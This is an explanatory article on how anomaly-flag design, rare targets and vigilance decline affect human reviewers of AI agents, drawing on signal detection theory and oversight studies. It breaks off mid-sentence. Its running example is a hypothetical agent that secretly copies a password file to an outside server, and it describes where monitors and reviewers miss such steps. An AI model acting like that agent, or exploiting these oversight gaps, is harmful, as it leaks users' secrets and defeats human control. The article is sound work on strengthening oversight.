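# How alert design affects whether human reviewers notice rare anomalies in AI systems

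## What an anomaly flag asks of a human reviewer

An anomaly flag is a visible mark, message or prompt that an automated detector places on an AI system's output or action because it may be wrong, unsafe or unauthorised. The flag is meant for a reviewer, the person who monitors the system and can question or stop it. Whether the reviewer finds the problem behind the flag depends partly on the flag's colour, size, contrast, movement and place on the screen. It also depends on factors other than appearance, such as how often the reviewer has seen a real anomaly before and how often the detector has flagged something harmless. Researchers have mostly studied these questions outside AI oversight, in people who watch displays for long stretches, search images for targets or respond to alarms. Studies of people overseeing AI are few and recent.

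An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as browsing websites, running code or editing files, without a person directing each step. A reviewer might have a queue of agent runs and open any run to see its trace, the record of what the agent planned and did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a real interface much like this, called Magentic-UI. One panel lists the task, the planned steps, each action and short summaries. Another shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. Tabs let the user move between runs.

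Suppose an agent asked to tidy a project folder copies a file of passwords to an outside server at step 41 of 60. A detector scores every step and marks suspicious ones with an amber badge, which appears beside step 41 and on the run's row in the queue. A reviewer who looked only at the tidied folder would find nothing wrong, which is why it helps to watch steps as well as results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, argues that agents make errors at rates and in patterns that output review does not detect, so people have to assess an agent's conduct while it runs.

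### From the flag to the action

The badge at step 41 helps only if the detector fires and the reviewer looks at the badge, reads it, judges the step correctly and acts in time. Each of these can fail separately.

A detector that marks suspicious steps has little to flag when the fault is a step the agent never took. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology firm run several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One task was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and five of ten attempts ended with a wrong result. In most of those, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although its header was visible. Detectors also change over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a monitor calibrated last quarter may keep the same interface while different cases reach people. A reviewer who sees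 the same screen as before has no reason to suspect the change.

Once the badge appears on the screen, the reviewer has to look at it. Salience is the degree to which something draws attention through physical properties such as contrast, colour, size or motion. It differs from importance, since a blinking advertisement can be salient without being important. It also depends on the surroundings, so an amber badge stands out in a grey list but not among forty other amber badges. The distance between the badge and where the reviewer is looking matters too. Eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and come back to review, so a badge may well appear while the reviewer is looking at another part of the screen or at another program.

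A badge that shows only "policy anomaly, 0.83" may catch the reviewer's eye but still leave them with a long trace to work through. Participants in the same study complained that the trace text, plans and screenshots were wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point the first time.

Reviewers can also believe an agent's log too readily. One participant ordering a pizza added two side dishes, read in the log that three items were in the cart, and believed it, though the browser showed only two. In a later study with twelve participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.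 Twelve participants is a small sample, and none of these studies tested a badge like the one at step 41. Still, the result suggests that speed and confidence are not reliable signs that reviewers are judging well.

The reviewer must then act on the flag. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the powers this requires: to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions it has staged but not completed. Any of these can come too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if an agent keeps working while a query waits for an answer, a refusal may arrive after other effects have followed. In the folder example, the passwords have already leaked by the time anyone sees a badge on the completed copy. The reviewer can change the passwords to limit the damage, but only a check before step 41 could have prevented it.

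Making a flag more visible can prevent only some of the failures between the flag and a correct action. Suppose that each of the five stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, given that the previous one succeeded. The flag then leads to a timely and correct action for 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of anomalies. If a perfect visual design made every reviewer notice every flag, that would rise to about 66 per cent. These figures are invented, and better visibility might also help reviewers read the flag, but the remaining third of anomalies would be lost at stages where visibility is not the main problem.

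### Rare flags and rare anomalies

Rare flags and mostly false flags are easily confused problems that call for different remedies. Suppose one agent run in a thousand contains a real anomaly, a share called the prevalence. If a strict detector flags two runs in a thousand, a reviewer who handles a hundred runs a day sees a flag about once in a working week. If a lax detector flags one run in ten, the same reviewer sees ten flags a day but a real anomaly only about once a fortnight, so almost every flag is false.

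Anomalies are equally common in the two queues, but the detectors create different problems for reviewers. With the strict detector, reviewers may not expect a badge, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. With the lax detector, reviewers notice the badges but have learnt that most are false, so they are likely to open the run late, skim it or dismiss it. A larger or brighter badge could plausibly help with the strict detector. With the lax detector, it would mostly make false badges harder to ignore, and it is better to improve the detector so that it raises fewer of them.

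These problems can occur together. Even the strict detector in this example flags two runs for every real anomaly, so at least half of its flags are false. So when rarity hurts detection in an experiment, it matters whether the experimenters made the targets rare, the warnings rare, or both.

### Signal detection theory

A reviewer might miss an anomaly because they can't tell it from a normal case or because they are reluctant to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. Reporting a real anomaly is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Reporting a normal case is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of real anomalies that the reviewer reports, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of normal cases that the reviewer reports.

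The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Normal cases vary in this, and their evidence forms a bell curve. Anomalies form another bell curve of the same width, further along the scale. The reviewer sets a cut-off and reports whatever falls above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

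d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. About 84 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who reports 84 per cent of anomalies and 16 per cent of normal cases has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion, c, of about −½(1 − 1) = 0. A criterion of zero means the reviewer favours neither answer, and a positive one means the reviewer needs more evidence before reporting an anomaly, which leads to fewer false alarms and more misses.

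| Reviewer | H | F | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Less discerning | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |

The reluctant reviewer and the less discerning one both miss 31 per cent of anomalies, so a supervisor who counts only misses cannot tell them apart. The reluctant reviewer separates good steps from bad ones as well as the balanced reviewer does, and might catch more anomalies just by reporting on weaker evidence. The less discerning reviewer needs clearer information or more training, because urging that person to report more would raise false alarms along with hits.

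The same formulas apply to detectors. The strict and lax detectors could be the same software with different thresholds, in which case moving the threshold changes c but not d′.

The false-alarm rate (F) is far easier to estimate than the hit rate (H). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adjudicating flagged cases to count the false alarms. When anomalies are rare, nearly every case is normal, so dividing the number of false alarms by the total number of cases gives a fair estimate of the detector's F. Its H remains unknown because the anomalies it missed are among thousands of runs that nobody has opened. For human overseers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping synthetic failures and known bad outputs into the stream and counting how many they catch.

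### What an oversight interface has to support

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring AI as a signal detection task in which overseers notice and interpret cues, gathering evidence until it warrants stepping in. On that account, the amber badge is one of several cues and does not decide the case by itself, and the criterion is the point at which a reviewer has enough evidence to intervene.

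Their framework gives three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available in time, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. These match the stages from the detector's firing to the reviewer's judgement fairly closely. Intervention has two more preconditions, capability and feasibility. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness and an accurate grasp of the situation, while feasibility covers the effort, cost and risk of stepping in. People discussing alert badges can easily forget willingness and cost. A reviewer may be nearly sure that step 41 is bad and still hesitate to halt a run that a customer is waiting for, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and its developers tried it on four cases, including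 hiring and air traffic control, by filling in a template. It organises the problem well but doesn't measure how many anomalies overseers catch.

European law will soon require something similar. *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers both to monitor the systems' operation with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies" and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU legislation in Annex I, from 2 August 2028.

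How an interface might help people do this is still largely unsettled. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most existing work as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked overseers themselves, in four workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Each participant received, on paper, 82 student answers that an AI system had already graded, and had twenty minutes to check them, or about fifteen seconds per answer.

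Most participants in the study by Faas and colleagues began by regrading everything themselves. They soon found this inefficient, and several found it frustrating. From the discussions, Faas and colleagues drew four requirements for an oversight interface. It should make the overseer's role and responsibilities clear, help the overseer understand what the AI can do and how it reached its decisions, let the overseer contribute something meaningful, and allow exchange with colleagues and with the AI. Two groups addressed the first requirement by leaving out the accept-or-reject choice for each answer, because people tend to redo every item when each one has a button. An agent queue with an "approve" button on each step would probably have the same effect.

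All four groups also wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on a subset, and one participant proposed starting where the AI was least confident. This ordering would work as a flag and save the overseer a lot of reading, but the overseer would reach the answers that the AI had graded incorrectly but confidently last, or never.

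## Why rare targets are missed more often

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, see-through pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

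Most of the evidence suggests that rarity makes people more reluctant to report targets, not worse at recognising them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1 to 30 per cent) with medium prevalence (40 to 60 per cent) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The direction of the criterion shift is much less in doubt than its size, which is probably overestimated because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

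### Giving up sooner and demanding more evidence

In 2010 Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target (summarised in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). In the folder example, a reviewer might close the trace at step 25 and never reach the copied passwords at step 41, or might read step 41 and, wanting more evidence, decide that the copy is probably a backup.

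Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't show whether people missed rare targets because they looked at fewer items or because they required stronger evidence before reporting one. Someone who looks at fewer items finds fewer targets, but also has fewer chances to mistake something harmless for a target. Both rates therefore fall and the calculated criterion rises, just as it would if the person had looked at everything but required stronger evidence. Eye tracking can distinguish the two. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which 10 per cent of displays contained a target, and people had never looked directly at 76 per cent of the targets they missed. If reviewers behave similarly, urging them to report on weaker evidence will do little to help them catch anomalies in steps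 they never open.

Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many misses might be slips of the hand. A person who has answered "no target" dozens of times in a row may press the same key again before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, people caught these mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Hout and colleagues also found the effect. In their task, slips were highly unlikely and nobody could end a search early, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023). Slips therefore seem to explain part of the effect, mainly in fast and repetitive tasks. An undo key is easy to add to a review queue and would catch some of them.

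The result from Hout and colleagues also fits poorly with the early-quitting account, which Becker and colleagues tested directly. Some of their 193 participants saw still displays of 24 letter-like shapes for six seconds each. Others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with new shapes entering as old ones left, and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Those watching the moving shapes had no individual searches to end, so if early quitting caused most of the misses, rarity should have lowered their detection rate less. Across both kinds of display, people found 48.4 per cent of targets when 40 per cent of the displays (or six-second stretches) contained one, and 43.5 per cent when 10 per cent did. This gap did not differ reliably between still and moving displays.

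Becker and colleagues suggest that people inspect an item only if it stands out enough or looks enough like the target, and that this threshold rises when targets are rare. People then inspect fewer items in a still display and end the search sooner, while in a moving display they let more items go by without inspecting them. If they are right, a more salient badge could help because it would be more likely to pass the raised threshold.

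However, the experiment is a fairly weak test of how much early quitting matters. The five-point gap is much smaller than the one in the 2005 experiment, and a difference between two gaps that small is hard to detect. The participants also worked at home without eye tracking, so some may have "quit" the moving display by looking away. The experiment does show that people can miss more rare targets even when they have no search to end early. The effect could therefore still occur in a reviewer who watches agents live and has no cases to close.

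### When missing more is rational

A reviewer who misses more rare anomalies may be making the best decision available. Suppose that the reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The reviewer should then report a case only when it is more likely than not to be an anomaly. Before anyone looks at the case, the odds of an anomaly are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. In the bell-curve model, evidence that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves multiplies these odds by e raised to the power d′x. The odds become even when d′x equals ln[(1 − p)/p], so the best criterion is

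c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At a prevalence of 50 per cent the logarithm is zero, and so is c. As anomalies become rarer, c rises and the hit rate falls, although the reviewer's eyesight and judgement stay the same. For a d′ of 2 the results are:

| Prevalence | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
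| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 agent runs, of which 100 contain an anomaly. With the criterion that minimizes total errors at that prevalence, the reviewer finds about 10 anomalies, misses about 90, and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. With the criterion at zero, the reviewer would find about 84 anomalies but raise about 1,570 false alarms. A reviewer who reported nothing would make 100 errors, so when misses and false alarms count equally, careful review prevents only about five errors.

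The trouble lies in counting both errors equally. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p)/(kp)] / d′

At a prevalence of 1 per cent there are 99 normal cases for every anomaly, so the criterion c returns to zero if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. The reviewer should then accept about 19 false alarms for each anomaly found. A leaked password file could easily do more harm than 99 needless checks of a few minutes each. But that harm affects the decision only if the reviewer feels it, and a reviewer whose manager complains about every halted run may weigh misses and false alarms quite differently from the organisation.

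Under the same formula, if clearer information raised d′ from 2 to 4, the best hit rate at a prevalence of 1 per cent would rise from 10 to 80 per cent, even if misses and false alarms were weighted equally. Rarity would still lower the hit rate, since the same reviewer would find 98 per cent of anomalies if half of the cases contained one.

### Rare targets that are easy to see

A horizontal line among vertical ones is very easy to spot because people don't have to check the lines one by one. Rich and colleagues used this kind of search in 2008, and Kunar and colleagues list it among the tasks in which the low-prevalence effect occurs. An amber badge in a grey list is a similar target, so reviewers may not respond to rare flags even when they stand out.

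The causes seem to differ between easy and hard searches. Rich and colleagues traced the misses in their easy search mainly to hasty responses. When they made people wait before answering, people no longer missed rare targets more often in that search, but they still did in a harder search for letters. A short delay before a reviewer can approve a run might therefore prevent some careless approvals of runs with a visible badge, but it would probably help less with an anomaly buried in a long trace.

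*Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, so a person who overlooks a target once could well see it another time. People missed the same low-contrast targets more consistently, and drawing attention to these targets reduced the misses somewhat. If a reviewer overlooks a visible badge one time in ten, purely by chance, a second independent look would reduce the misses to one in a hundred. This is a reason to leave a badge on the screen until someone deals with it. The reason is weaker if the reviewer has already decided that the run is fine, because the second look is then hardly independent of the first.

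These experiments differ from the reviewer's situation because the participants knew they were searching for a target and were looking at the display when the target appeared. A reviewer may be looking elsewhere when a badge comes up.

### Radiologists and baggage screeners

Laboratory volunteers lose nothing when they miss a tool or a letter, so the effect also needs testing in trained people with real responsibilities, such as radiologists who screen for breast cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per thousand women screened. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test cases to the ordinary work of a screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. They later had radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the cases contained a cancer. The radiologists missed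 30 per cent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 per cent in the session. Because the images were the same, the gap cannot be explained by some cancers being harder to see than others.

The best-known miss rate for baggage screeners is much higher, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of rarity. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite a miss rate as high as 95 per cent from undercover tests at American airports. Without a matching test in which weapons were common, we can't tell how much of this was due to rarity and how much to good concealment or poor procedures. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a more controlled result, in which newly trained American security officers missed rare threats in simulated screening. In their meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and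 novices in how far the criterion shifted.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The very rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Becker and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by varying which of two letters was rare. Half of the displays contained one of the letters, so targets in general were common, but people still found the rare letter less often (37 per cent of the time) than the common one (41 per cent). A reviewer who deals with minor permission errors every day may therefore still miss the rare agent that sends passwords to an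 outside server.

### How feedback makes the effect stronger

Caruso and colleagues found that the effect of rarity was larger in studies that told people after each display whether they were right. In these studies, the criterion shifted by nearly one standard deviation more than in studies that gave no feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that a "no target" answer was correct, which teaches people to keep giving it. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable influence, but all six estimates for them came from a single publication.

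Without feedback, people's reluctance to report rare targets can even reverse in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale. As one category became rare, people without feedback widened it to include items they would earlier have left out. In visual search, removing feedback usually only weakens or eliminates the low-prevalence effect. Many reviewers of AI systems rarely learn whether their decisions were right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how reluctant they become. A queue that immediately marked every dismissed flag as "confirmed harmless" would recreate those laboratory conditions.

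### Adding cases with known targets

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, to split each display in two and to force a delay before the answer. None removed the effect, although the delay helped in easy searches. Having two people examine each case has given mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but they had to pick something in every display, including the great majority that contained no target. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

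Inserting extra cases that contain known targets can help people find more of the rare ones. Peltier and Becker report that, of seven manipulations in a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback had this effect. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to report a target.

Becker and colleagues scattered such cases, which they called probes, throughout the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among eleven or twelve shapes resembling an L. Each student completed one block of 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a target, and another block with 50 probes or practice displays added. Students found more of the real targets in the block with the added displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent in every condition.

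The benefit depended heavily on how closely the probes resembled the real targets. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, the students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking of 32 other students suggested why. They looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently probed letter. Probes also reduced the share of targets they never looked at from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent, although the students inspected no more items in displays without a target. A fourth experiment, with 81 students, found a benefit for the frequently probed letter even when the probes gave no feedback, so much of the benefit seems to come from the added targets themselves.

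Searching in better places would count as a gain in sensitivity, but Becker and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c) because false alarms were so rare. In the fourth experiment, the hit rate rose from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent. If the false-alarm rate had started at 1 per cent, a change in the criterion alone could have produced that rise while increasing false alarms only to about 1.6 per cent, and an experiment of this size might not detect that difference. The eye movements make a real gain in sensitivity plausible, at least for targets that look like the probes.

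The need for resemblance is a serious limit for AI oversight. An organisation can insert fake password leaks into a queue, but not a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Probes might also draw reviewers' attention towards familiar failures and away from others, although the second experiment found no clear drop in detection of the letter that never appeared in a probe. It is also uncertain whether probes work better than simpler arrangements in professional settings. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its full title, that inserting catch trials, which are test cases of this kind, "does not improve sensitivity over double screening".

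### Rewards, pledges and bad news

Paying people more for finding rare targets should make them less reluctant to report one, if they respond sensibly to incentives. In experiments that Hadjipanayi and colleagues review, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that participants combined the value and prevalence of targets in nearly the way that would earn them the most. Two other groups reported contradictory results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues then ran four online experiments, with 36 participants each, in which people searched for three possible targets under a time limit. When rarer targets earned larger rewards, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same, but prevalence still had more influence than reward. The simplest explanation for the improvement is that people used a lower criterion for the valuable targets, though fewer misses and faster answers do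 not show whether sensitivity rose.

Kunar and colleagues tested incentives that cost nothing. In five experiments with 20 people per condition, participants searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a target. Most of the experiments used mammograms with a cancerous mass added. The participants had no medical training but had learnt to recognise the masses.

| What participants received | Images | Misses | False alarms | What changed |
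|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports that they were missing about 40% of cancers | Mammograms | Fewer | More | Criterion |
| False reports that both their misses and their false alarms were high | Mammograms | No clear change | More | Criterion |
| A pledge to search as well as they could | Letters | Fewer | No clear change | Sensitivity |
| The same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change | Neither |
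| A text saying that the research might help save lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change | Criterion |

Of these remedies, only the pledge raised measured sensitivity, and only in the letter search. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people searching for cancer may already have been motivated, leaving the pledge little to add. The text about saving lives looks attractive because it reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms. But the statistical evidence that it shifted the criterion was weak, and with 20 people per group, a modest rise in false alarms could have gone undetected.

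The false reports of poor performance moved the criterion much more clearly, but an organisation could hardly keep lying to its reviewers about their work. The second experiment also suggests that doing so may produce more false alarms without finding more cancers.

### Changing what labellers see

Many detectors learn from examples that people have labelled, so the low-prevalence effect can enter an oversight system before anyone reviews an alert. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Their 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which the instructions for an earlier version of the task described as cancerous cells. A third of the pictures had known answers and came with feedback.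 The rest came without feedback, and blasts always appeared in 20 per cent of them.

Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the pictures that came with feedback. When that share was also 20 per cent, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts in the other pictures and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the normal cells. When it was 50 per cent, misses fell and false alarms rose, as happens when people lower their criterion. The results may differ from those of the probe experiments because this task is harder. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but a normal cell can look like a blast, so people who are readier to say yes soon mistake normal cells for blasts.

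Collecting more opinions does not reliably solve the problem, because rarity makes every reviewer more likely to miss the target. If each of three people independently has a probability q of recognising a target, the majority recognises it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is smaller than q when q is below one half. Three reviewers who would each find 40 per cent of anomalies find only about 35 per cent by majority vote. Epping and colleagues found this effect in older data from students who classified blood cells, 10 per cent of which were blasts. Individual students missed 51 per cent of the blasts on average, and majority votes among seven students missed more.

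Asking for probabilities helped. Half of the conditions on DiagnosUs had participants state how likely a blast was, and averages of nine such answers missed fewer blasts than nine yes-or-no answers did when the feedback pictures matched the true prevalence. Epping and colleagues then used the pictures with known answers to correct the probabilities, with the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

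Here p is the stated probability of a blast, f is the corrected probability, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the known answers. Correcting each person separately made matters worse, and averages of the corrected answers still missed about 55 per cent of blasts. But the averages were consistently too low, so a second correction, applied to the averages, could raise them. Misses then fell to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at only about 3 per cent. The second correction leaves the pictures in the same order of suspicion, so it doesn't make the group better at telling blasts from normal cells. It moves the cut-off for averages that already separated the two well.

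Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the different sets of labels. When the feedback pictures matched the true prevalence, the yes-or-no labels missed 28 per cent of the blasts, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24 per cent. A detector trained on human labels can reproduce much of the labellers' reluctance to report rare targets, and the anomalies it misses will reach the reviewer without a badge.

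## How detection falls during long periods of monitoring

People who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as a session goes on, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. It differs from the low-prevalence effect because detection falls even though the signals stay equally rare.

### Mackworth's clock test

Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War, when British observers using airborne radar to look for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study these misses in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a clock hand that jumped once a second and reported when it made a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour,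 or roughly one jump in 150.

Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour of each two-hour session and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*. In later studies the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks the decline began within the first few minutes.

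Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Interrupting reviewers may therefore help more than telling them to concentrate harder.

### What makes the decline steeper

Faint and brief signals are harder to keep detecting. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites three studies in which signals that were stronger relative to the background improved detection overall and kept it steadier over time. Corcoran and colleagues made a series of sounds abruptly louder halfway through a session, and people detected more signals for the rest of it. The change may have helped partly by breaking the monotony, as Mackworth's telephone call did. Longer signals also improved detection, up to about four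 seconds.

These findings support using a salient flag and are another reason to leave it on the screen. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the existing research that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. A badge that stays beside step 41 is that kind of signal, while a notification that disappears after two seconds is more like Mackworth's double jump.

Signals are also harder to detect when people don't know when or where they will appear. People respond faster and more accurately when signals come at regular intervals. When signals can appear in several places, people detect fewer of them and favour the places where signals are most likely. An interface can make location predictable by always showing its badges in the same column, but it can't make real anomalies occur at predictable times.

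People also detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the ordinary events between them come faster, and their performance tends to decline more steeply over time. This happens even when experimenters keep the share of events that are signals the same. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, probably because people can no longer rest between events. A reviewer who goes from watching one agent live to watching four may see four times as many steps per minute, while the share of steps that are anomalous stays the same.

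The effect of monitoring several sources at once is less clear. When Jerison had people watch three displays, performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. A steady detection rate can therefore mean that reviewers' performance is mediocre the whole time.

### Comparing a signal with a remembered standard

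In 1979 Raja Parasuraman sorted vigilance tasks by whether people could see everything they needed for a judgement at once. In a simultaneous task, they can compare things directly, as when a reviewer looks at two versions of a file side by side. In a successive task, they must compare what they see with a standard held in memory, such as a list of permissions the reviewer read that morning. Parasuraman concluded from earlier studies that sensitivity fell over time only in successive tasks with a high rate of events, and not always in those.

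He tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so people had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only when people did the successive task at the faster rate.

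A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in far more kinds of task. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from symbolic ones, such as a particular digit. The table shows the average fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a session, with the number of conditions in brackets.

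| Comparison | Signals | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous | Symbolic | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive | Symbolic | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The average fall over all conditions was 0.71. See and colleagues divided each fall by the statistical error in the effect of time, so these numbers are not differences in d′ and don't show how many more signals people missed. Parasuraman's pattern holds for sensory signals in successive tasks, where losses were larger when events came faster, but the largest average loss in the table was in simultaneous tasks with slow events.

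Checking an agent's steps against remembered permissions is a successive task with symbolic material. Only eight of the conditions in the meta-analysis were of that kind, so it provides the least evidence about the tasks most similar to AI oversight.

### Why detection falls

One explanation for the decline is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, which leaves less capacity for telling signals from other events. Another is that the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so their thoughts drift even though their capacity is intact. A third is that people start a session expecting too many signals, particularly if practice contained a lot of them, and need stronger evidence before reporting one as they correct that expectation.

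These explanations can be hard to test by checking whether sensitivity falls or the criterion rises, because people raise so few false alarms in many vigilance tasks that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016.

Suppose a person's true d′ stays at 4 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 84 to 69 per cent. The false-alarm rate falls from 0.13 to 0.02 per cent, but the experimenter will probably count no false alarms in either block of 200 ordinary events. Since z(0) is infinite, the experimenter might substitute half a false alarm, or 0.25 per cent, in both blocks. The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.8 to 3.3, although the person is as good at recognising signals as before.

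Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals among other words. Some people also saw lures, names of animals without four legs, which prompted false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini (2017) disputed their case in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignore much of the earlier literature, and they consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses in every vigilance task.

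### Separating the causes with psychometric curves

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found a way to separate these causes by varying how strong the signals are. They plot the share of events that people report against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve, and compare the curves from the start and end of a session. In the version that Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used, the probability of a report is

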